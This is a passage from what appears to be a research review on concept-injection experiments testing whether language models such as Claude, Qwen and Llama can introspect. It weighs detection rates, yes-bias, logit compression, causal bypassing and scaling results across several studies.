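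| Qwen2.5 7B | Ferrara | 96 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | Ferrara | 96 | 95% | 90% | not tested |

These rates are not directly comparable. Lindsey counts every trial, but Lederman and Mahowald leave out garbled replies, which could be as many as 95% of replies at the worst settings. Ferrara leaves out answers that the scoring software could not read. Hahami and colleagues count only complete successes, so they have no separate hit rate. Their baseline of zero is the chance of guessing the word, not a false positive rate.

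### Why "apple"?

Lederman and Mahowald used Lindsey's prompt and his 50 words, and added 771 nouns. They injected each concept at many layers and strengths, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the answer. Claude 3 Haiku judged the replies and was told to be very lenient about how they named the concept, so that "weather" would count as correct for "lightning".

Even so, when Qwen named an unrelated concept, it said "apple" about 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. This may be partly because Qwen treats "apple" as a typical word. When told to "Name a word", it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. But it gives only 2% when asked for the first word that comes to mind, and Llama hardly ever answers "apple" to either request. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open.

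They argue that detection in these models is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying it, and then guesses. The wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, and for Qwen this held even when the apple guesses were excluded. If a model had partly perceived "ocean", we would expect mistakes such as "boat". But the lenient judge would have counted "boat" as correct, which removes most near misses from the wrong answers and weakens the argument.

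A better test is to stop the injection before the model starts to answer. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, it detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept far less often, especially after injections in the middle and later layers. This suggests that many of the correct names probably came from the vector pushing the model towards the word while it wrote. The timing also fits this explanation, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

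The same thing could explain why Opus 4.1 named some concepts correctly, because Lindsey's injections also continued while it answered. The workspace study is more favourable to Claude, since Sonnet 4.5 could usually name a concept injected only during the question, although its answer was prefilled with a claim that it had detected one.

### Probability matching and priming

Detection might also have a less interesting explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald call probability matching. Injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model assign a higher probability to text about bread. The actual text is a conversation about neural networks in which the model has replied "Ok", so the model now assigns a low probability to ordinary text. It could infer from this mismatch that someone has injected a thought, without any access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to working out that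 you are drunk because the world is spinning.

To test this, they showed the model a transcript of the same conversation with a fictional model and asked whether the fictional model had an injected thought. As before, they injected the concept into the model reading the transcript. If that model was only judging how odd the text looked, it should have answered "yes" as often about the fictional model as about itself.

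The model also said "yes" about the other model, although its only evidence was the word "Ok", so probability matching does happen. But it usually said "yes" more often about itself. This gap reached 51 percentage points in Qwen, for injections about a quarter of the way through its layers, and 15 points in Llama. In Qwen's later layers the gap shrank, and at the highest injection strengths it reversed.

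Lederman and Mahowald used priming to test whether the models were simply more willing to attribute a strange thought to themselves than to others, and found that they were not. They replaced the scripted "Ok" with the concept itself, so that the model seemed to have blurted out "Blood." for no reason. Even then, neither model ever claimed to detect a thought of its own without an injection. But when the models read the same exchange about another model, Qwen suspected an injection in 58% of trials and Llama in 29%.

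When a concept was injected, priming made both models detect the injection more often and improved their naming of the concept even more. Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 10.5% to 30.9% at the layer where priming helped most, and Llama's from 4.5% to 17.1%. Because priming put the answer in the text, this is what one would expect from a model that notices a disturbance and then looks for clues about its content. Priming also showed probability matching in reverse. When Qwen judged the other model, an injection of "blood" could reduce its suspicion from 58% to 34%, presumably because "Blood." no longer looked out of place.

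Lederman and Mahowald first concluded that the models had direct access to their own states, but in an appendix to a later version they explain why they lost confidence in this. The transcript about the other model was much longer than the original prompt. When they gave Qwen an equally long transcript and said it was about Qwen itself, detection of early injections dropped just as much. With a short prompt about another model, the "yes" rate rose, though it often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. Prompt length therefore explains much of the gap that had seemed to show direct access, and the rest depends heavily on wording.

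The difference between detection and identification does not depend on this comparison. It would remain even if detection turned out to be an inference from odd text, or partly a greater readiness to say "yes", but then it would not be a gap within introspection.

### What a small model can report

Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and varied the question they asked it. The middle column of the table shows the average over every layer and injection strength they tried, and the last column shows the result for the best combination.

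| Task | Chance | All settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and name the concept, with Lindsey's prompt | 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Choose the concept from ten | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Choose the concept from two | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Say whether there was an injection of a given word | 50% | 19.6% | 60% |
| Judge the strength, in four categories | 25% | 18.3% | 70% |

The averages fall below chance partly because incoherent replies count as failures. The best scores are also weak evidence because they seem to come from very few trials. Percentages such as 20, 60 and 70 suggest about ten trials per setting, and the published word lists contain ten concepts. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%, and random guessing between two options would get at least six out of ten right 38% of the time. The match with Anthropic's 20% is therefore better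 seen as a coincidence than as a replication, although it suggests that a small model can sometimes produce the kind of answer Anthropic reported from Claude.

Hahami and colleagues consider the strength result their most surprising. They told the model that they had injected a thought and asked whether it was weak, moderate, strong or very strong. The "source" in their title refers to the injected concept, not the position of the injection in the text, so they claim that the model can detect how strong the injection is but can't identify the concept.

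The 70% score doesn't show that the model can judge strength. At the best setting the strength was always 9, so the right answer was always "moderate", and a model biased toward that answer would have scored well without detecting anything. To show this ability, a model has to change its answers when the strength changes. Averaged over all strengths, the model did worse than chance.

A later version of the study used a better test, in which the model had to say which of two sentences contained the stronger injection. The model scored far above chance, but only when the injection was in early layers. In the first version, accuracy was higher for injections in later layers, which is another reason to doubt that the original task measured the same thing as the new one.

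The later version also tested whether the model could locate the injection. The model read ten numbered sentences, with a concept injected into one of them, and completed a scripted answer that began "Yes, I detect an injected thought." For a few concepts, it chose the right sentence in all 50 trials. Again, this worked only when the injection was in early layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs another 10 to 15 layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that the disturbance fades in the meantime. When two concepts were injected at once, the model never named both, and when asked how many there were, it never chose two.

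Because the script already includes the answer "yes", a model could succeed at this task without being able to tell whether anything had happened. Zou and colleagues removed the scripted answer and had models read ten labelled words, then either give the label of the altered word or answer "none".

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
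| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time, so all three models did well. However, Zou and colleagues made the conditions favourable by choosing the layer and strength that worked best for each model and keeping the 300 concepts that it located most accurately in preliminary trials. The averages also include some poor results. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection in 87% of trials that had none.

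### Ferrara's stricter test

Ferrara tests whether a model can tell that its computation has changed. Ferrara injects no concepts, so the model has nothing to name. The model reads an ordinary test question, such as a school arithmetic problem, while software scales its activations, sets them to zero, adds noise to them or replaces them. The model must then say whether its computation changed and how confident it is. The main experiments changed activations at layer 16, and only while the model was reading.

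Ferrara compares the answers with three controls. The first repeats the same question with nothing altered, which reveals a model that always answers "yes". The second adds a random vector to the activations. Other injection studies made this vector as long as the concept vector, but a random vector of equal length usually disturbs the output less, so a model that reacted only to the amount of disturbance could seem to recognise the concept. Ferrara therefore adjusts the random vector until it changes next-word probabilities as much as the targeted alteration does. The third control gives the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model, to find out how much an outside reader could infer.

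No model passed, although the controls were not always as strict as planned. Ferrara acknowledges in *OWMI*, the project's software page, that only one of the eight models had a random control with a matched effect. For Mistral 7B the random vector had an effect 41% too large, and for the other six Ferrara fixed only the vector's length. The outside reader was also the weakest of the three that the design called for. Neither problem changes the result, because the models already failed the simplest comparison, in which nothing was altered.

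The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a trial with an alteration gets a higher detection score than one without, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

Over 11,216 pairs of trials, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B together scored 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5. A statistical test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The other six models contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each in a separate experiment, so the evidence about them is much less precise. The headline figure of more than 78,000 measurements includes the controls and measurements for several other questions. Three models also showed no detection in a further 19,520 measurements, in which the alterations were made at different depths and to different components.

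That precision can mislead, because the two models hardly varied their answers. In the eight-model experiment, Qwen2.5 7B answered "no" in every readable trial, altered or not, and Mistral nearly always answered "yes". Constant answers give an AUROC of 0.5 even if a model can tell the conditions apart. Qwen did state lower confidence in its "no" when that answer was wrong. Its confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 when nothing had changed, which separates the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara also reports that probes could find the alterations in both models' activations, and that a version of Qwen trained for the task passed the test, so the scoring method can register success.

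One of Ferrara's controls also complicates the claim that no model can detect when its computation changes. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 7% of trials with a targeted alteration, 5% with no alteration, and 38% with a random vector. Ferrara interprets this kind of difference as a reaction to disturbance, not access to the altered component. But the question was whether the computation had changed, and adding a random vector does change it, so "yes" was the right answer. That answer could still reflect a general push towards "yes". The most secure conclusion is that the models did not detect Ferrara's targeted alterations, which were not concepts and may have been harder to detect than the injections in other studies.

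### Failures of detection and of identification

Ferrara's results and Hahami's near-chance score on the yes-or-no question are failures of detection. The apple answers are failures of identification, as are the poor scores of Llama 3.1 8B when it had to choose the concept from a list. In Ferrara's study, Llama 3.1 8B could not tell altered trials from unaltered ones, but in Zou's it found the altered word four times as often as it would have by guessing. Failing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Rubin and colleagues make the same point about their sentence task, where the score depended heavily on which layer received the injection.

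In Zou's results, models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could often report where a change to their own states was. These results count against the claim that small models compute nothing usable about such changes. But identifying an injected concept requires different information from locating a change, so the capability explanation could still be right about identification if weaker models can detect a change without identifying the concept.

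Trained denial cannot easily explain answers like "yes, an apple", because a model that gives them is not denying that it has inner states. It may lack the information, or it may not have learned how to put the information into an answer. Denial is a more plausible explanation for Qwen2.5 7B's constant "no", but not for the results from Mistral, which said "yes" almost every time and still could not tell the difference.

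Lindsey's 20% for Opus 4.1 counts only replies that also name the concept, and the largest open models do worst at naming. If the frontier models' advantage is in naming, training an open model to stop its denials should make it correctly report more often that something happened, but hardly increase how often it names the concept correctly.

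## Could a correct answer come from something other than introspection?

A model can correctly report an injected thought without having detected it through introspection. Adding a large vector to the model's activations disturbs everything it computes afterwards, and that disturbance might produce a "yes" without any self-observation. Finding no false positives on control trials can't rule this out, because those trials contain no disturbance. Critics have therefore looked for the side effects that each rival explanation predicts, and nearly all of these critics have worked on open models.

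### A push towards "yes"

An injection may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tested this on small open models, chiefly a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. Godet injected the vector that separates "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" from the same greeting in ordinary type, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Without the vector, the model always answered no. With a strong enough injection, it sometimes answered yes, and random vectors had a similar effect. But the same injection also sometimes made the model agree that 1+1=3.

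Counting answers hides most of this effect, so Godet measured the gap between the scores that the model gives to the two words before the software draws one. This gap is called the logit difference:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}} = e^{\Delta} \ \text{ at temperature 1}$$

A model that firmly answers no has a large negative $\Delta$. As Godet increased the strength, $\Delta$ rose in much the same way on both questions, and it also followed the same pattern across layers for both. At a strength of about 6, the model said yes to the question about thoughts and no to the arithmetic question only because $\Delta$ crossed zero slightly earlier on the first. This difference could be mistaken for selective detection.

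Godet's explanation is that $\Delta$ is near zero on average, so almost any disturbance moves an extreme value towards zero. A model that normally gives "no" a very high probability then gives it a lower one, and occasionally outputs "yes".

Godet injected the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model is already computing its answer, which may be the noisiest place. A reader who repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models, with vectors made by Lindsey's recipe, got mixed results. Injecting "sandwich" raised $\Delta$ on the detection question well before it affected the control question, but the two effects were much harder to separate for "water". Injecting "confusion" shifted both answers together. Injecting "bomb" pushed the answer further towards no, perhaps because of safety training. Random vectors of the same length had less effect than concept vectors, so the content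 of the injection made some difference, at least in these models.

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, ran a much larger version on 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. The model read Lindsey's explanation of the experiment, and then had to answer yes or no either to the detection question or to a factual one such as "Is the Earth flat?" The introspection score is the extra movement on the detection question:

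$$S = \left(\Delta^{\text{inj}}_{\text{detect}} - \Delta^{0}_{\text{detect}}\right) - \left(\Delta^{\text{inj}}_{\text{fact}} - \Delta^{0}_{\text{fact}}\right)$$

Here "inj" marks the value with an injection and 0 marks the value without one. A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average was 0.013, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, but individual models ranged from +4.14 for Qwen 1.7B to −2.83 for Qwen 32B. The interval is too narrow, because with scores this far apart, an average over fourteen models is uncertain by at least one point in either direction.

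Although the shifts are scattered, Sridharan found that their size depends on how confident the model was to begin with. If an injection shrinks every $\Delta$ by the same fraction $k$, then $\Delta$ changes by $-k\Delta$, and the most confident answers move the most. Qwen 32B roughly fits this pattern. Its $\Delta$ started at −2.4 on the detection question and rose by 0.7, and it started at −8.9 on the factual questions and rose by about 3.6. Both moved 30 to 40% of the way to zero. The model's very low score therefore mainly reflects that it was less sure about injected thoughts than about plain facts, and a model that was surer about injected thoughts could get a high score in the same way.

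To check that this was compression towards zero and not a bias towards "yes", Sridharan reversed the questions, asking the model either whether this was a control trial with no injection or whether the Earth is round. A bias towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, while compression would weaken it. The correct answer weakened in several models, including Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B. Gemma 1B went the other way on both questions, and Qwen 14B became more likely to say that an injection trial was a control. Mistral 123B behaved as an introspective model should, moving towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the facts. When Sridharan plotted individual questions by their starting value, most of the irregularities disappeared.

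However, compression alone can't explain why a model would clearly favour "yes" after an injection, because shrinking $\Delta$ towards zero raises "yes" only to even odds. The averages also cover 35 combinations of depth and strength, while Lindsey found the effect in Claude only within a narrow range, so averaging could have hidden a real effect at a few settings.

### How good are the replies?

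Lindsey anticipated that injection might push the model towards "yes" in general, and reported that the vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to 20 unrelated questions. Godet objects that Lindsey did not publish the data behind this control, and Sridharan objects that counting answers is the wrong measure. Suppose an injection raises the logit difference $\Delta$ by 5 on two questions, one starting at −3 and the other at −10. The chance of a "yes" rises from 5% to 88% on the first, but only from 0.005% to 0.7% on the second, where a count of answers would probably show no change. The control therefore works only if Claude was about as sure that it had no injected thought as it was of its answers to the control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Claude's logit differences on both kinds of question would settle this, but Anthropic has not released them.

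Theia Vogel, who ran a separate injection study on a Qwen model, replied to Sridharan that the noise came from leaving the injection on while the model answered. Vogel turns the injection off before the model answers, so the model can react only to traces left in its activations at earlier positions. This also stops the vector from directly pushing the concept's name into the reply, an effect Sridharan calls concept leakage. The criticism of Sridharan's experiment is fair, but it applies equally to Lindsey's, where the injection also continued to the end of the answer. Better evidence on this point is Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Qwen3 235B detected injections about as often when they stopped before the answer.

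*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, offers a more direct reply. The study tested two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, with seven versions of the prompt. One version gave the share of trials containing an injection as only 20%, when it was half, and included an instruction to be conservative. Both models still detected a moderate share of injections and reported none on control trials. When the prompt did not mention injection and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, false positives rose and detections fell, much as they did for Opus 4.1. A strict answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

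The effect persists when the prompt is reworded, so it does not depend on one particular phrasing. This is weaker evidence against yes-bias, because a general push towards "yes" would also persist.

Macar and colleagues' opposite-direction test is more informative. Suppose that some concept vectors trigger a "yes" only because they happen to point partly along a direction $w$ that promotes "yes". Detection then requires

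$$w \cdot v > c$$

for some threshold $c$, which must be positive because the model says no when nothing is injected. If $v$ passes the threshold, $-v$ cannot. The researchers took pairs of concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference both ways round. They used 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and 1,000 pairs that it usually missed. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the first group and 3.2% of the second, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

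They also looked for the direction that best separated the average detected concept from the average missed one, and swapped parts of the vectors between the two groups. Giving detected concepts the missed concepts' component along this direction cut their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their original component and swapping everything else cut it to 44.4%. Both swaps also raised detection of the missed concepts, from 8.8% to about a third. So this direction carries much of the signal, but far from all of it.

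These results rule out a simple "yes" direction, but they are consistent with compression. A disturbance could weaken a firm "no" whichever way it points, so compression predicts that opposite vectors will sometimes both work. It less readily predicts the large difference between the two groups of concepts, unless the vectors for detected concepts are more disruptive. Comparing vectors from the two groups that disturb unrelated answers equally would show whether disruptiveness explains the difference.

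### Finding the altered sentence

Godet avoided this problem with a test that doesn't ask for a yes or no. Every trial contains the same amount of disturbance and the model only has to locate it, so noise can't help it answer correctly. The model reads five sentences, one of which has a concept injected into it, and identifies that sentence. Guessing scores 20%. For each set of sentences, Godet injected the same concept into every sentence in turn, so a vector that merely made the model answer "sentence 3" would produce the wrong answer four times in five.

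Godet expected small models to fail, but accuracy rose above chance at around a billion parameters and kept improving with size. Gemma 3 27B got 49 of 50 answers right at its best layer. Godet wrote that the result "has updated me quite a bit" and now suspects that small models can detect an injection but can't or won't report it. Zou's word-location task, which also let the model answer "none", later gave broadly similar results.

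Other people then changed the question. Qwen2.5 14B picked the sentence containing the injected thought 89% of the time when asked which sentence contained it, 90% when asked which was the most abstract, 80% when asked "Which stands out?" and 5% when asked "Which do you prefer?" The injection therefore doesn't make the model choose that sentence regardless of the question, but it does seem to change how the sentence reads. Godet accepts this and takes it to describe what an injected thought is like to the model, which might well perceive it as abstract or as standing out.

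Another reader changed the text of one sentence without altering the activations. The table shows how often the models named the changed sentence as the one with an injected thought.

| Change to one of the five sentences | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injected into the activations | 90% | 90% |
| Typing errors | 100% | 100% |
| All capitals | 92% | 85% |
| Translated into French | 87% | 87% |
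| No change | 20% | 20% |

In a further test, one sentence carried an injection and another, the decoy, had typing errors. The model picked the decoy 94% of the time, and warning it about a decoy hardly helped. When the decoy was in French instead, the model picked the injected sentence 60% of the time and the decoy 37%. The model seems to choose whichever sentence stands out more, and an injection is one of several things that can make a sentence stand out.

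As Godet intended, the location task shows that small models carry usable information about where an injection occurred, which yes-bias can't explain. It does not show that they recognise the injection as a change in themselves. A model would do equally well if the injection made it misread the sentence and it then reported that sentence as odd.

A reader of Godet's post tested whether the words Llama 70B uses during long self-descriptions match its activations at the time. When it wrote "loop", its activations tended to be more repetitive ($r = 0.44$), and this relation disappeared when it used the word to describe other things. Noise from steering can't explain this result, because the test used no injections. But the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and nobody changed the activations to see whether the words would change as well.

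### Causal bypassing

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a problem they call causal bypassing, which affects nearly every experiment of this kind. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes with it. They hope the intervention changed the report by changing the state, but it might have produced the correct report directly, without the model using the state.

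The two had run such an experiment with colleagues. They trained GPT-4o to choose between flats, refrigerators or holidays on behalf of a hundred invented people, each with randomly chosen weights for five features. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The model was then asked how much each feature mattered. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights actually driving its choices, compared with 0.10 for a copy without this training. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Even so, the training could have taught the model both how to choose and a separate fact about how it chooses, which it could recite without examining its own decision process.

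In an injection test, a model can name the concept without introspecting, because the injected vector itself makes the word more likely. Morris and Plunkett at first thought that detecting an injection didn't have this problem. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with being injected, so they saw no way for it to cause the statement "I detect an injection" except through the model's altered state.

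In a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post, Derek Shiller described how a model could give a correct answer without introspecting. He imagines that somebody bets a playwright $1,000 that the word "aardvark" will not fit naturally into the play they are writing. The play is about Wilder Penfield, a neuroscientist who stimulated his patients' brains, and in the next scene Penfield asks a patient whether they feel anything. The playwright has the patient say yes, and that they see an aardvark. The "yes" does not report an experience, because the playwright included it only to get to the aardvark. Similarly, a model pushed towards "bread" could claim to detect something only because that lets it say "bread". Language models do plan some words ahead, so the idea is not far-fetched. Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge it.

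A model might say yes only because that lets it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey tested a prompt that invites the model to discuss any concept even after answering no, and the results for Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Macar and colleagues used the same wording on two open models, and also a harsher one that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, whereas a model that said yes only to talk about the concept should have stopped doing so.

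Morris suggested asking about the wrong concept as a stronger test. If a researcher injects "masquerades" and asks whether the model detects a thought about oceans, answering "yes" would not help the model bring up masquerades. Sridharan made almost exactly this comparison. For each of 50 concepts, he injected either the concept named in the question or one of the five least similar to it. The mismatched injections moved the models towards "yes" about as much as the matching ones, and none of the 14 models showed a reliable difference.

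Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models do not introspect, because a model that could read its own thought would know that it was not about oceans. The result does show that their answers did not depend on the content. But it also counts against Shiller's playwright explanation, since a playwright would have had no use for a "yes" about oceans. The result fits compression and Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion, that models detect that something has happened without identifying what, equally well. Which of those two is right matters much more for the question of introspection than whether the playwright explanation is.

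### Noticing that something is unusual

A model might react to its own altered state but detect only that the state is unusual. Lindsey suggests such an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, and warns that the mechanism behind the results could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized". In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller adds that a mechanism for noticing odd combinations of concepts would be unsurprising, since odd material deserves more attention. But a model can notice an oddity without representing it as its own, since it could just as well attribute the oddity to the text's author.

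Singh and colleagues turn this worry into two conditions that a test must meet. Like Song and colleagues, they require privileged access, so nobody should be able to find the correct answer from the input alone. They also require second-order computation, because a language model uses its activations in everything it does, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Singh and colleagues draw a comparison with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it, and a model would have to do something similar.

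A 1977 psychology study shows why the condition of privileged access needs checking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people which words had influenced their answers, and asked outsiders to guess. The outsiders' guesses closely matched what the participants believed, but did not match the words' real effects at all. The participants seem to have used the same common sense as the outsiders.

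Singh and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for a method by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. Ji-An's team feeds the model short statements about behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and records its activations. They choose a direction in those activations and label each statement by whether its activations fall on the high or low side. The model then sees some labelled examples and predicts the labels of new statements. Llama 3.1 8B does this well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it can monitor its activations.

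But a direction in the activations usually corresponds to something in the text. Some of the directions came from a probe trained to recognise unethical behaviour, so the model could have done well by judging whether each statement was unethical. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, the resulting direction had no such meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. They also trained simple classifiers for directions found without any ethical labels, using the words' initial representations, before the model had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model's predictions about itself.

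Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found something similar when they had models estimate the strength of their own competing beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or, as a misleading text had claimed, Rome. The labels sorted each belief's strength into three groups. Gemma 3 27B got 48% right for the true belief and 42% for the false one. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57% and 50%. For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers were only slightly ahead. The comparison in this study is less even, because the classifiers could learn from hundreds of examples and the models from 30.

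A classifier's success shows that the task can be done without introspection, so the task is not a valid test of it, but the model may still have introspected. The shuffled labels don't rule out introspection either, since a model might have access to its meaningful states but not to an arbitrary direction, just as people can report a mood but not the average activity of a random set of brain cells.

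### Can a model tell an injection from a suggestion?

Injection tests meet the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But ordinary and injected trials alone cannot distinguish noticing an injection from noticing an unusual state, so Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting. In these trials, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but the researchers inject nothing into its activations.

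They first let the model choose between reporting an injected thought and reporting nothing, as Lindsey had. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern of very few false positives and a fair number of detections. By this measure, Llama would be considerably better at introspection than Opus 4.1. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported anything. But Llama and Qwen3 also often reported an injected thought on gaslighting trials, where the only unusual thing was an instruction they could read.

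That mistake is excusable when there are only two options, because "injected thought" describes an imposed obsession better than "nothing" does. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama 3.1 70B then performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen3 32B mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed. Whenever a model had passed the two-option test with a particular wording of the prompt, it failed the three-option test with that wording.

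Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports do not track injections in particular, but not that the models can't introspect. They point out that telling where a thought came from is a separate ability from noticing it. Someone with a tune in their head may not know whether they heard it in a shop an hour ago or it came to them unprompted, but they can still be right about which tune it is. Similarly, an instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably makes a model's activations represent bread, so a model that reports a thought about bread has described its state correctly and is wrong only about the cause. The failure therefore weakens the claim that models detect interference more than the claim that they sense what they are representing.

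Passing would not have settled the question either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could pass by simply reacting to some telltale sign of an injection. They would be more persuaded by an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers when the signal is strong. They would also want the signal to be separable from whatever triggers it. Macar and colleagues have begun to trace the components involved in detection, which Singh and colleagues cite as a first step.

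### The burden of proof

In the December 2026 review for Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, Shiller judges that complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection". This verdict rests on Shiller's stated assumption that we should not expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who did expect it could read the same messy results as a weak ability partly hidden by noise. Shiller's assumption seems more reasonable for now, because self-observation has no obvious use in current training.

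The same assumption puts the burden of proof on laboratories with private access to their models. Lindsey's main result is not enough on its own to meet it. Llama 3.1 70B does better than Opus 4.1 on a similar two-option test but fails when it has to tell an injection from a suggestion, so success on the simpler test doesn't indicate an ability that open models lack. The workspace study's test of Sonnet 4.5 doesn't answer the objections about detection either, because the model's reply was prefilled with a claim of detection.

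Anthropic could test most of these alternative explanations with existing methods. It could publish Claude's logit differences on the detection and control questions, stop the injection before the answer, ask about concepts that it did not inject, and include gaslighting trials. If Claude passed these tests where the open models failed, capability or training would have a real difference to explain. If Claude failed too, its advantage over small models would lie in detecting that something is unusual, or in naming what is being pushed into its answer. Training or capability might still explain that advantage, but it would not be a gap in introspection.

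## Do larger and more capable models introspect better?

If the capability explanation is right, introspection should improve with general ability, even among models trained the same way. The two training explanations don't predict this. If training taught every model in a family to deny inner states, the largest could fail as badly as the smallest, and a small model with suitable training could beat a large one. Better scores from more capable models would therefore favour the capability explanation, unless those models are just better at taking the test.

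Researchers usually measure the capability of open models by size, meaning the number of parameters (or weights). Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models, so researchers compare them by release date and benchmark scores.

### Nine Claude models

Lindsey ran the injection test on nine Claude models and compared them at the layer and strength where each did best. From newest to oldest, they were Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. This is also roughly their order of capability, although Opus 3 beats the 3.5 models in some areas. None reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 named injected concepts most often, but among the other seven, Lindsey found that performance "does not strongly correlate with model capability".

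The top scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are weak evidence that more capable models introspect better. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 as an update less than three months after Opus 4, so the two probably share most of their training. If scores were unrelated to capability, the two most capable of the nine models would take the top two places one time in 36. If we count Opus 4 and 4.1 as one model, the most capable of eight would come first one time in eight, so chance could plausibly explain the result.

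The test also had too few trials to rank the other models. With 50 trials per setting, chance could easily explain why one model succeeded five times and another twice. Lindsey calls the set of models "not well-controlled". The Claude models differ in training data and post-training as well as capability. Post-training alone can change a model's score, as it did for variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse.

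The two Opus models, which did best at telling injected words from text, also did best at using earlier activations to judge whether they had meant to say a word. When Lindsey simply asked "What are you thinking about?", the Opus models and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the rest. These results suggest that the Opus models really differ from the others, but they can't show that capability is the reason. In the experiment on controlling internal states, by contrast, older and less capable models usually showed a larger difference between being told to think about a word and being told not to.

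### Open models of different sizes

Open-model families allow a better comparison because one developer trains several sizes in similar ways. An independent researcher ran 24,600 trials on six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They injected four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean) and asked each model whether it noticed anything unusual about its processing. An automated judge scored the replies.

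| Parameters | Detected the concept | Failed control trials | Difference | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 56.2% | −34.8 | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 26.1% | 38.9% | −12.8 | 19.5% |
| 3 billion | 33.9% | 5.5% | +28.4 | 3.5% |
| 7 billion | 39.8% | 8.5% | +31.3 | 3.1% |
| 14 billion | 42.4% | 1.4% | +41.1 | 0.2% |
| 32 billion | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8 | 43.9% |

The difference rises steadily up to 14 billion parameters, then drops sharply at 32 billion. Most of the drop comes from the scoring. The 32-billion-parameter model often replied that, as an AI, it had no thoughts, and the judge counted this as a failure even when nothing had been injected. Excluding these replies, its difference is +20.0, still only half that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

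Dropping refusals also makes the comparison uneven. The largest model refused in 58% of trials with the weakest injections and in none with the strongest, so strong injections make up a larger share of its remaining trials.

The researcher nevertheless concluded that introspection improves with size across the full range, because a coding version of the 32-billion-parameter model never refused and reached +58.5. But that version was trained differently, and the researcher didn't test the smaller coding models that Alibaba also offers. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of coding training.

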